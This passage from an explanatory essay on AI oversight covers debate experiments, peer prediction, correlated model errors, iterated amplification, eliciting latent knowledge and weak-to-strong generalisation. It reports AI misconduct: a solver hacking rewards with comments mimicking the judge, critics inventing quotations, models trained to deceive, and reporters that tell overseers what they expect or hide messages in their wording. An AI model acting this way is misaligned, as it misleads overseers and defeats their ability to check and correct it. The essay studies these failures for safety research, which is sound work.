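Carro and colleagues also required debaters to argue in line with the general statement assigned to their side. A debater who claimed that the United States had only funded research also had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, while the opponent could point to Concorde. The rule was meant to stop two models trained to be truthful from arriving at the same position in different words. But it also made the debater on the wrong side defend a sweeping claim, and a debater free to choose its own falsehood might have picked one that was harder to refute. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that assigned statements can't show how judges would cope with the most misleading claims a debater could find. They also wrote the statements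 themselves and didn't have experts verify them.

A judge's mistaken belief isn't private information about the question. Someone who knows about Concorde learns nothing about aircraft from hearing that the judge thinks no such plane exists. The debaters in this experiment didn't know what each judge believed. Knowing might have helped them choose their arguments, but it wouldn't have helped them work out which statement was true. So the experiment tests whether debate can correct a judge whose knowledge is nested in the debaters' and who is wrong about something they know.

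The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that the larger models already knew most of the facts. They also instructed models to hold false beliefs, but a model that then ignores a good argument may only be following its instructions.

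Combining several people's verdicts looked more promising. Carro and colleagues put human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate had no measurable further benefit.

### When the debaters train against the judge

The debaters in these experiments were people or models that had already been trained, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to debate could make judges more accurate. It used the hidden-story questions, and the researchers assigned each debater a side.

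The mathematics experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* are closer to the original proposal. The researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging its final answers. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, whose reward rose as the judge's confidence in the solution fell. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge.

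Without a critic, the model learned reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written to look like the judge's own. The judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

With a critic, the model didn't learn these tricks. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, which matters more in practice than the two extra points. Developers who use a judge because they have no answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

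The critic itself did not become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but their critics hadn't been through training that rewarded bluffing.

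In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic with the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses similar work by Wells and co-authors (2026), who trained models to debate mathematics in front of a weaker judge. Their model's solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse. The DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and co-authors used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve, but they don't show that this explains the different results. In the DeepMind researchers' own early runs without a word limit, the critic also won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers.

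### What the judge knows and the debaters don't

None of these studies gives the judge relevant, true information that the debaters lack. Their results are therefore evidence about nested knowledge, and they do not show whether debate can use what only the overseer knows.

In his talk, Michael gives the example of what a person wants from an AI system, which may differ from what she says she wants. Debaters need to understand her values to know which arguments are worth raising. Because people value different things, one debater can't serve everyone equally well. This difficulty doesn't arise with questions about a story, because the right answer is the same whoever asks.

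Researchers could adapt the hidden-story experiments to study overlapping knowledge by removing a few pages from the debaters' copy, giving those pages only to the judge, and asking questions that require both her pages and theirs. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment could already write to the debaters between rounds, so a judge could use those messages to say what her pages contain. Comparing her accuracy with that of a judge who never saw the pages would show whether the debate used them.

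## What changes when several systems know different things?

Debaters usually know the same things because they are copies of one model. But an overseer could consult systems that have learned different things, such as one trained on hospital records and another on drug interaction research. Each might then correct the other or add something the other doesn't know, even if the overseer knows less than either.

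### Measuring what a second debater adds

Young works out how much two models with different knowledge could gain from debate. Young represents every possible output as a point in a space with many dimensions, and each model can produce only the outputs in its own subspace, a flat slice of that space. An output scores higher the further it lies in one preferred direction, w.

Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to the ones already used, until either subspace has none left. The floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is 90°. If two subspaces are identical, all their principal angles are 0°.

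The best score a model can reach alone is the length of the shadow that w casts on its subspace. Call this K for the better of the two models. Young assumes that debate gives the pair access to every combination of their outputs. The other model can then add a part of w that lies at right angles to the better model's subspace. If that part has length η, Pythagoras' theorem gives a pooled score of √(K² + η²), so the advantage of debate over the better model alone is

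Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

A little extra knowledge adds almost nothing to the score of a model that already does well. If K is 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds only about 0.006, while an η of 0.6 adds 0.2. Each further debater also adds less than the one before. If the first model scores 0.5 and each new one has an η of 0.5, the pooled score rises to 0.71, then 0.87, then 1.

Young also links the advantage to the principal angles, but only when the angles all equal θ and w is spread evenly across the subspaces. In that case, η = K tan(θ/2). Since θ is at most 90°, tan(θ/2) is at most 1 and debate can add at most 41% to K. Young's claim that the advantage grows without bound as the models become more different therefore doesn't follow.

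Outside this special case, small angles don't guarantee a small advantage. Suppose each model's subspace is a single line, the two lines are 5° apart, and w is perpendicular to one of them in the plane they span. The models score 0 and 0.09 alone but 1 together, because the mathematics sets no limit on how much they can magnify the slight difference between their lines. It seems doubtful that two nearly identical language models could do the same.

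### Revealing knowledge and combining it

Young distinguishes three ways the debaters' knowledge can be related. If they share everything relevant, η is 0 and debate adds nothing. If only one has relevant private knowledge, η is again 0 by Young's own definition, because that model knows everything relevant and scores as well alone as the pair would together. Yet debate is supposed to help in this case by making that model reveal what it knows. In the example meant to illustrate the case, both models have something to add. One has the floor, the other has the wall, and w points halfway between them, so each scores 0.71 alone and they score 1 together.

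Debate between a better-informed model and a worse-informed one could still help an overseer who doesn't know which is which. Young's formula leaves out this benefit because it compares debate to relying on the better model alone, as though the overseer could already identify that model.

In the remaining case, which Young calls compositional, a good answer requires knowledge from each system. For example, one system knows that a patient takes a certain medicine, and the other knows that this medicine makes the planned anaesthetic dangerous. Both facts are needed to recognize the danger to the patient.

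Competition can stop debaters from combining such facts. In Young's game, each debater either shares its best information or holds it back to argue for its own position. Suppose the resulting answer is worth 10 points if both share, 6 if neither does and 2 if only one does. Each debater receives these points, plus a bonus if it holds back, which represents the reward for competing. One debater moves first, and the other sees that move before choosing.

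With a bonus of 3, the first debater gets 10 by sharing and 9 by holding back, so both share. With a bonus of 5, the second debater would still share if the first did, but the first gets 11 by holding back. The second then holds back too, and the answer is worth only 6. The first debater does better by holding back when the bonus is above 4, the difference between what the answer is worth when both share and when neither does.

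The game assumes that holding back helps a debater win, but whether it does depends on the judge. The game also rewards both debaters for the quality of their joint answer. The debate game of Irving and colleagues is zero-sum, so debaters have no shared reward as a reason to cooperate.

### Why identical debaters can still be useful

Young concludes that debate between copies of one model has no advantage, but in complexity theory two equally informed debaters can help a weak judge answer questions far beyond her own ability. The results differ because Young assumes that the judge scores every output perfectly. Such a judge could ask one model for many answers and keep the best, so she wouldn't need an opponent to point out mistakes. In the example of counting primes, Bob knew nothing that Alice didn't, but the judge couldn't have found Alice's error without him.

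Young acknowledges that real judges make mistakes, but says they don't matter when the debaters share all their knowledge, because debate and a single model would reach the same result. The mathematics experiments with a weak AI judge suggest otherwise, since the solver and critic were the same model, yet without the critic the solver learned to fool the judge. Young's formula is therefore better read as a limit on what pooling two models' knowledge can add to an answer. It doesn't measure how well debate protects a judge who can't tell good answers from bad.

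Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, start with a perfectly rational judge, who benefits from debate only if the messages tell her something about the answer that she couldn't get from what she already has. The same test separates nested from overlapping knowledge, but here it applies to what the debaters say rather than what they know, so two debaters with plenty of private information can still fail it. Chen and colleagues show that when each debater cares only about winning, there is always an equilibrium in which their messages are unrelated to the truth, as in cheap talk, so competition may lead to informative arguments but doesn't guarantee them.

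They also tested pairs of different models on finding errors in GPT-4's answers. A judge who always sided with the right model when the two disagreed would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone. To see how close debate could come to that improvement, they compared three sets of instructions, which told debaters to compete, to try to reach a consensus, or to work together by adding missing evidence and conceding good points. The scores below are averages over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, using a version of F1 that puts more weight on finding errors than on avoiding false alarms.

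| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 77.3 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |

Competitive debaters often misrepresented what the task required and sounded more certain than they should have, while debaters seeking consensus tended to drop disagreements that mattered. Collaboration worked best, but it beat the better model by only 2.6 points. GPT-4o-mini also acted as the judge, so the experiment provides little evidence about an overseer who knows less than both debaters. The collaborative debaters cooperated because they were prompted to, and a system with its own aims might not.

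### Persuaders who check each other

If systems do have their own aims, an overseer might hope that their rivalry will reveal the truth. In the earlier courtroom example, a prosecutor who chose the investigation got 420 of 700 defendants convicted, although only 210 were guilty. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also order any investigation, and the judge sees every result. The defence would investigate the 420 further and clear the 210 who are innocent. If the judge was going to acquit a group that included some guilty defendants, the prosecutor would investigate that group. As long as anyone's guilt is in doubt, one of the two lawyers can gain by revealing more, so the judge ends up knowing the truth about all 700.

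But competition can also reduce what people learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give the example of two drug companies, each of which can reveal how well its own drug works for each customer or reveal nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. For every 100 customers, the companies' sales are:

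| | B reveals nothing | B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A reveals nothing | A 25, B 25 | A 40, B 20 |
| A reveals | A 20, B 40 | A 34, B 34 |

Companies A and B each sell more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both revealed what they know. If each could also test its rival's drug, each would want to publish the results, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

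Gentzkow and Kamenica call a situation "Blackwell-connected" if, whatever the others reveal, each sender can alone produce any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. They prove that competition is guaranteed to leave the receiver with at least as much information as collusion would, whatever the senders want, if and only if this condition holds. The receiver still may not learn everything. If both lawyers wanted convictions, for instance, neither would expose the other's weak evidence. They also describe a result from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in which senders can withhold evidence but not forge it. All the information is then revealed if, for every possible truth, at least one sender wants it known.

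The condition is easier to meet when the systems can reach the same evidence. Two coding agents meet it if each can run any test on the whole program and show the overseer the results. If each has logs that the other can't see, they are more like the drug companies, because neither can expose what the other hides. Even then, adding competitors may help. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) studies senders who can each disclose only the quality of their own proposal. Each sender discloses more as the number of senders grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

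These models also assume that producing evidence takes no resources and that the receiver can process all of it. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that, as a result, no sender can drown out another with useless messages. When the receiver is a human reviewer, an AI system could easily drown out another system this way.

### Aims that cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to conversations in which the user has knowledge of her own. The AI systems all observe the same things and differ from one another only in their objectives. The user's knowledge overlaps with theirs, but she may also have observed something they haven't.

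The main condition is that some weighted average of the systems' aims, after adding or subtracting a constant, is within ε of the user's for every action and every state of the world. No single system has to share her aims. In one example, a doctor consults models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose there are three drugs, and each company's model scores the patient's health out of 100 but adds 30 points if the doctor prescribes its own drug. On average, the models then add 10 points whichever drug she picks, so the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would.

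Each company commits to a way of conversing, for example by training a model and releasing it. The user, who knows how each model behaves, responds as well as she can. Collina and colleagues prove that if a single perfectly aligned system could lead her to the best action given everything she and the systems know, then at every equilibrium her utility is at most 2ε lower than it would be with that system.

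To see why, suppose one of the systems switched to being perfectly helpful. The user would learn the best action and take it, whichever system had switched. At equilibrium no system gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise. That average matches the user's own payoff to within ε, so the switch could raise her payoff by at most 2ε, which means she was already within 2ε of the ideal.

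The argument fails if the systems know different things. One helpful system could then reveal only its own part of the evidence, and what the user did next might depend on which system had switched. In another version by Collina and colleagues, the user tests all the systems and then relies only on the one that serves her best. This version doesn't assume that an ideal system could lead her to the best action, but it still assumes that all the systems have the same observations.

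Having several reports isn't enough if the parties making them don't compete. Collina and colleagues describe a trial in which two-thirds of defendants are guilty and each lawyer acts as though the other didn't exist. Of 300 defendants, 200 are guilty, so the prosecutor expects the judge to convict everyone and says nothing. The defence truthfully names 100 guilty defendants and groups the other 100 guilty defendants with the 100 innocent ones. The judge breaks ties in favour of acquittal, so she acquits that whole group. She is right about 200 of the 300, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer.

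The guarantee also depends on the systems' biases cancelling out. In the drug example, they cancel out if every patient needs one of the three drugs. If the doctor could also prescribe nothing, the average model would favour any drug over none by 10 points. ε would then be 5, and she could lose up to 10 points even with the guarantee. Every company prefers its own drug to no drug, so competition gives none of them a reason to argue for prescribing nothing.

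Collina and colleagues suggest that biases might also cancel because developers all try to match the user's values and err in random directions. With enough systems, the average would be close to the user's values. For 100 combinations of action and state, their formula requires about 415 independently trained systems for the average to be within 0.1 of those values, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability.

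Their experiments give some support to the idea that combinations can do better than individuals. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's values. They then collected ratings from 100 rewordings of the same prompt. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. With average human ratings of films as the target, the improvement was about 71%, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single version. The researchers chose the weights using the target ratings, which is fair for testing whether a good combination exists. The theorem requires only that one exists, not that the user knows it. But 100 rewordings for one model don't closely resemble 100 companies with their own interests, and the films experiment shows that the errors needn't be evenly scattered around the target.

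### Scoring systems by each other's answers

The overseer may not know the systems' goals or be able to judge their answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt peer prediction, a method economists developed to get honest answers when nobody has an answer key. Their version rewards a system if its answer helps a small model, which we can call the scorer, predict another system's answer.

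1. Two systems answer the same question.
2. The scorer estimates how likely the second system's answer was, without seeing the first system's.
3. It reads the first system's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. The first system's score is the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.

The systems then swap roles. With more systems, every pair takes a turn.

A scorer can reward honest answers without knowing the right ones if it knows how the systems' answers relate. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, make independent mistakes, and say "yes" as often as "no". They agree on 68% of questions. Before seeing the first system's answer, the scorer gives each possible answer from the second a 50% chance. After seeing it, the scorer gives a 68% chance that the second's answer will match. The first system scores ln(0.68/0.5), or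 about 0.31, when the answers match and about −0.45 when they don't. If both systems answer honestly, the first averages about +0.07. If the first always said the opposite of what it believed, the answers would match only 32% of the time, and it would average about −0.21.

If both systems lied, however, they would agree as often as before and again average +0.07. The theorem that Qiu and colleagues use shows that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium yields a higher score, but it doesn't rule out others that yield the same one.

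The theorem also requires the systems and the scorer to share a prior over each system's possible answers. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker version for systems and scorers that start from different beliefs, provided there are many of each and their beliefs are independent draws from the same population. The number needed depends on how strongly answers are related and how much beliefs vary. If the paper's measures of these sum to 1 and there are four possible answers, the bound requires about 720 systems and 720 scorers to ensure, with 95% probability, that no system can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Far fewer might be enough in practice, and the experiments used only a handful.

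Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then tried to restore its accuracy using peer prediction scores. A scorer with 135 million parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. The scores did this better the larger the systems were relative to the scorer, and still worked when the systems were over 100 times larger. Models that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. They explain the scores' improvement by comparing the scorer to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of a case herself, but a less capable one relies on each witness to predict what the next will say, so an honest witness helps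 her a lot and a dishonest one badly misleads her.

This doesn't make a weak scorer better for every purpose. When the researchers compared scores with correct answers, a scorer with 0.5 billion parameters did best, while one with 7 billion gave wrong answers higher scores on average than right ones. A model with 7 billion parameters did better by judging the answers directly. Scores followed accuracy closely in mathematics but hardly at all in the humanities.

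Groups of dishonest systems are harder to handle. A scorer with 7 billion parameters favoured the deceptive systems once two of the four systems in a group were deceptive. A scorer with 0.36 billion parameters still favoured the honest systems at that point, but gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive.

Peer prediction rewards a system for reporting what it believes, even if the belief is false. If two systems always gave the same answer, right or wrong, each would average ln 2, or about 0.69 per question, ten times as much as the honest systems in the example. If all the other systems shared a misconception, a scorer that treated agreement as a sign of a good answer would penalise the one system that got the question right. In theory, a scorer that accounted for the misconception could use the right answer to predict the others' wrong one, but an overseer who had such a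 scorer would already know where the systems go wrong.

### When the systems share a mistake

All these schemes work worse when systems make the same mistakes, and current models often do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. Among more than 100 models with downloadable weights, mistakes became more similar as capability increased, even between models from different developers. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. When a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, the gains depended heavily on each knowing things the other didn't.

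Young offers the knowledge-divergence model as an explanation of these findings, since models that learn from the same data should have smaller angles between their subspaces. That is plausible, but Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of the models' answers, not of their internal representations. Also, small angles imply a small benefit in Young's model only if we assume an even spread.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and correlated errors, because when a key is wrong, the most accurate models will all appear to make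 the same mistake.

Shared mistakes limit what an overseer can gain by asking several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models made independent mistakes, a majority of them would be right about 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time.

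At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, which the researchers take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't show how much an overseer could learn by pooling what the models know.

AI models also tend to make similar errors when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If three equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their predictions reduces the error variance by only about 15% compared with using one forecaster. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be about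 53%. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

An overseer can therefore gain more from a less accurate source if it makes different mistakes from the sources she already has. Adding systems that always give the same answer as the first doesn't help her, however confident they sound. Her own judgement can still help her decide which answers to trust even if she is wrong more often than the systems, as in the earlier example with independent errors.

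## Can the overseer be made to know at least as much as the system?

Debate is meant to protect a judge who still knows less than the debaters. Other researchers have tried to reverse the nesting by giving the overseer enough help to know everything the system knows and more.

Debate is meant to solve what Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, calls the informed oversight problem. To reward an action well, an overseer has to know what the agent knew when it chose that action. Suppose an AI agent defending a company's network has to choose between two software updates. Both close the security hole that worries the overseer, but the agent has worked out that the faster update also opens another one. The overseer can read every line of both updates but hasn't spotted the new hole, so she gives the faster update a higher reward, and training teaches the agent to pick updates like it.

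Rewarding only the updates whose benefits she can foresee herself would be stricter, but it wouldn't solve the problem. The agent would have no reason to use anything it knows and she doesn't, and less careful developers would have more useful agents. She needs the facts that bear on the agent's choice, such as the second hole, but she doesn't need to understand everything about how the agent works. If she had all those facts, the agent would earn the most reward by choosing the update that is best given everything either of them knows.

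### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed giving the overseer at least as much knowledge as the system she is training by letting her use copies of it.

1. The overseer takes a question that is too hard for her and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
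3. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly.
5. The improved model replaces the old copies, and she moves on to harder questions.

One of the 2018 test problems can be pictured as an office of 64 clerks. Each clerk passes every parcel to one fixed colleague, and no two clerks pass to the same person. The question is who will hold a parcel after a given number of passes. Suppose the overseer has time for only three steps per question, and each step is either looking up one pass in the office records or asking the model one question.

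| Round | Passes she can handle | How she does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | Looks up each pass |
| 2 | 4–7 | Asks the model about 2 or 3 passes, twice, and looks up one more if needed |
| 3 | 8–15 | Does the same with 4–7 passes |
| 4 | 16–31 | Does the same with 8–15 passes |
| 5 | 32–63 | Does the same with 16–31 passes |

To trace 63 passes, she asks the model who has the parcel after 31, asks who has it after another 31, and looks up the last pass. Without a trained model, this would take 31 people doing three steps each. Decomposition works here because the model learned everything from the records in small steps, and she can retrace any of them.

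In the experiments, a short program, rather than a person, split up the questions. The model learned all five test problems almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues point out that these results don't show whether people can split up real tasks.

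### The induction behind it

The argument for safety is by induction. The first model knows nothing, so the overseer can supervise it by herself. If the current model answers honestly, the overseer and many copies of the model together know more than a single copy does. That lets her supervise the training of a slightly better model, which she can use in the next round.

The induction requires the overseer to know at least as much as the new model, not just the old one whose copies are helping her. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the overseer, with the model's help, also checks on the model as it changes during training.

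Christiano and colleagues make the weaker assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than a single copy. The collaboration can be very wasteful, since the model still has something to learn if ten copies together do 10% better than one. But a more accurate team doesn't necessarily know more, so it could still miss the second hole in the network.

Mistakes can also build up. Answering a question about 63 passes takes 31 answers, including the final one. If each has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, and any error makes the result wrong, the final answer is right about 73% of the time (0.99³¹).

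The models in the 2018 experiments began by answering at random, so almost everything they learned came through the overseer's decompositions. A current language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before anyone asks it to help with oversight, so even in the first round it may know things that the overseer can't work out by splitting questions.

### A standard for knowing enough

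In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what the amplified overseer would have to achieve. The definition compares her beliefs with those of the computation she oversees. A computation may never state its beliefs, so one has to infer them from what it does. For example, if a chess program gives up its queen, one might infer that it expects to win that way.

Let E¹ be the overseer's estimates, E² those inferred from the computation, and E those of someone deciding whether to trust the overseer. From that person's point of view, the overseer "epistemically dominates" the computation if

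E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹(X) | Φ(E¹, E²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. In words, whatever the person learns about what the overseer and the computation believe, she still expects the overseer's estimate to be right on average. A method of amplification is "ascription universal" if it can produce an overseer who dominates any given computation, under every reasonable way of inferring that computation's beliefs. More complex computations may call for more amplification.

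Suppose the overseer thinks a network is 95% likely to be safe, while the agent's behaviour implies that it puts the chance at 40%. If the overseer dominates the agent, someone who learns both figures should still say 95%. If that person would drop to 70%, the agent's belief contains information that the overseer's lacks. The standard resembles the definition of nested knowledge with the roles reversed, because the agent's belief must add nothing to the overseer's.

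Whether an overseer meets the standard depends on who is judging. Someone who knows a relevant fact that the overseer lacks can't consider her universal, however much help she has. Google's engineers might conclude that an overseer dominates their system, while users with different information disagree.

Some computations are easier for an overseer to dominate than others. If a program reasons from a few axioms, an amplified overseer can check how well the axioms fit past data and then follow the deductions. If it simulates every atom in a room, she also has to work out which atoms make up each person in the room. Christiano worries most about methods that work but are opaque. He thinks none of the practical schemes in the post could plausibly be universal without further ideas.

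### When the knowledge is an intuition

A model that reads medical scans shows how decomposition can fail. Suppose it has learned 1,001 faint patterns from a huge archive, each pointing to the right diagnosis 52% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time.

Each pattern is a mixture of thousands of pixels that no medical term describes, so the overseer can't ask about it. Asking whether there is a lump, or whether the edges look irregular, misses most of what the model uses. She can ask whether the scan looks bad overall, but then she is trusting the model's answer. If the patterns had names, she could have one copy of the model check each pattern and other copies add up the results. One of the five test problems from 2018 was a sum of this kind.

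In principle, she and her copies could rediscover the patterns from the archive. They would need about 2,500 past scans to tell even one pattern apart from a coin flip with reasonable confidence, and they would first have to know which of countless possible patterns to test.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, make a general version of this objection. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, may produce some knowledge with far fewer resources than people and their AI assistants would need to discover it through science. In their example, training a future model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute than training one that only predicts how it folds. Developers who insisted on the explanation would then fall behind those who didn't.

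### The diamond in the vault

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the overseer can't work it out herself. In the example from the 2021 report, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a video that looks just as good.

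To predict the video correctly, the model must in some sense have worked out that the thief would tamper with the camera. The developers therefore add a "reporter", an extra part of the model that uses its internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened, and hope it will answer honestly in harder ones.

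At least two reporters could get a perfect score in training. The "direct translator" puts what the model knows into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The training labels are the overseer's answers, so a reporter that predicts her answers from everything she sees matches every label. If she is right in every training case, the direct translator also matches every label, and no score based on the labels can separate the two. If she is sometimes wrong, the human simulator scores higher. In the hard cases, where she can't see the tampering, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

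Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work regardless of how the model thought. They rejected a method if they could describe one plausible case in which it would produce a bad reporter.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and supply the labels | The reporter simulates the best reasoning people could do, and still misses tricks that only the AI understands |
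| Have AI assistants improve people's understanding first | Gradient descent learns things that the assistants can't explain at a reasonable cost |
| Have people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best | That picture may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |
| Favour simple reporters | If the AI's picture of the world is huge, translating it may be more complicated than simulating a person |
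| Favour fast reporters | Translation may also take longer than simulating a person |
| Favour reporters that use the model's early calculations instead of the finished video | A thief may disable the camera before deciding whether to steal, which settles what people will believe before it settles what is true |
| Penalise answers that don't fit together across cases | The reporter learns to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply |

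The first three proposals are meant to improve the labels, and the other four are meant to make training produce the translator even if both reporters fit the labels equally well.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, held a contest for new ideas. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win by getting past all the counterexamples published so far, so the judges had to find new ones. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some other task, since true answers should be useful. But a reporter could hide messages to the second AI in its wording. If the developers controlled the wording, it could instead hide them in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

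Another entrant noticed that a human simulator can change its answer abruptly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, a little faster in each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", though almost nothing in the vault differs from the previous attempt. The developers could penalise such jumps. However, if the model stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the model's internal state but describes a very different world, so an honest reporter would also change its answer abruptly.

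These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they give little evidence of how often it would. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that some method works in every case.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, then every agent that is fully capable at earning the reward is dishonest and gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. They also proved that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the result may still be an agent that gives her best guess, if she would make mistakes outside training and the training method does not favor any agent over others that do equally well in training.

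The second theorem gives no probability, and real training methods favour some solutions over others, for instance because they are simpler. The theorem therefore does not rule out methods like those in the lower half of the table, or methods that look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes the case where the AI's picture of the world has nothing that corresponds to a diamond, which the 2021 report treats as a central difficulty.

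The Alignment Research Center's later research plan, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, involves looking inside the model. It includes, as an optional part, a tool for checking whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons. In the vault example, the tool would have to detect that the model predicts the video will show a diamond because the camera has been tampered with, even though the video is the same as usual.

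### Learning from a supervisor who knows less

Weak-to-strong generalisation uses labels from someone who knows less than the model, and relies on the model to go beyond them. Researchers test this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. In the best-known result, from 2023, Collin Burns and co-authors trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and it did better than GPT-2 on a range of language tasks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) recounts the suggestion by Burns and co-authors that the labels draw out concepts the strong model already has. They also found that they had to stop training early, before the strong model learned to copy its teacher's mistakes and became, in terms of the vault example, a simulator of its supervisor.

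A small example from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows how a student can overtake its teacher. The models have to predict a number y, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The strong model's internal features include y itself, but it hasn't learned that this is the number to predict. The weak model has only a noisy version,

√η · y + √(1 − η) · ζ,

where ζ is random noise with a variance of 1 and η is the share of the signal that comes from y. If η is 0.7, the weak model's best prediction is 0.7y plus noise with a variance of 0.21. Its average squared error is 0.3² + 0.21, or 0.30. The strong model trains on these predictions. It has no way to predict the noise in new cases, so it learns to answer 0.7y, and its error is only 0.09. In general, the error falls from 1 − η to (1 − η)².

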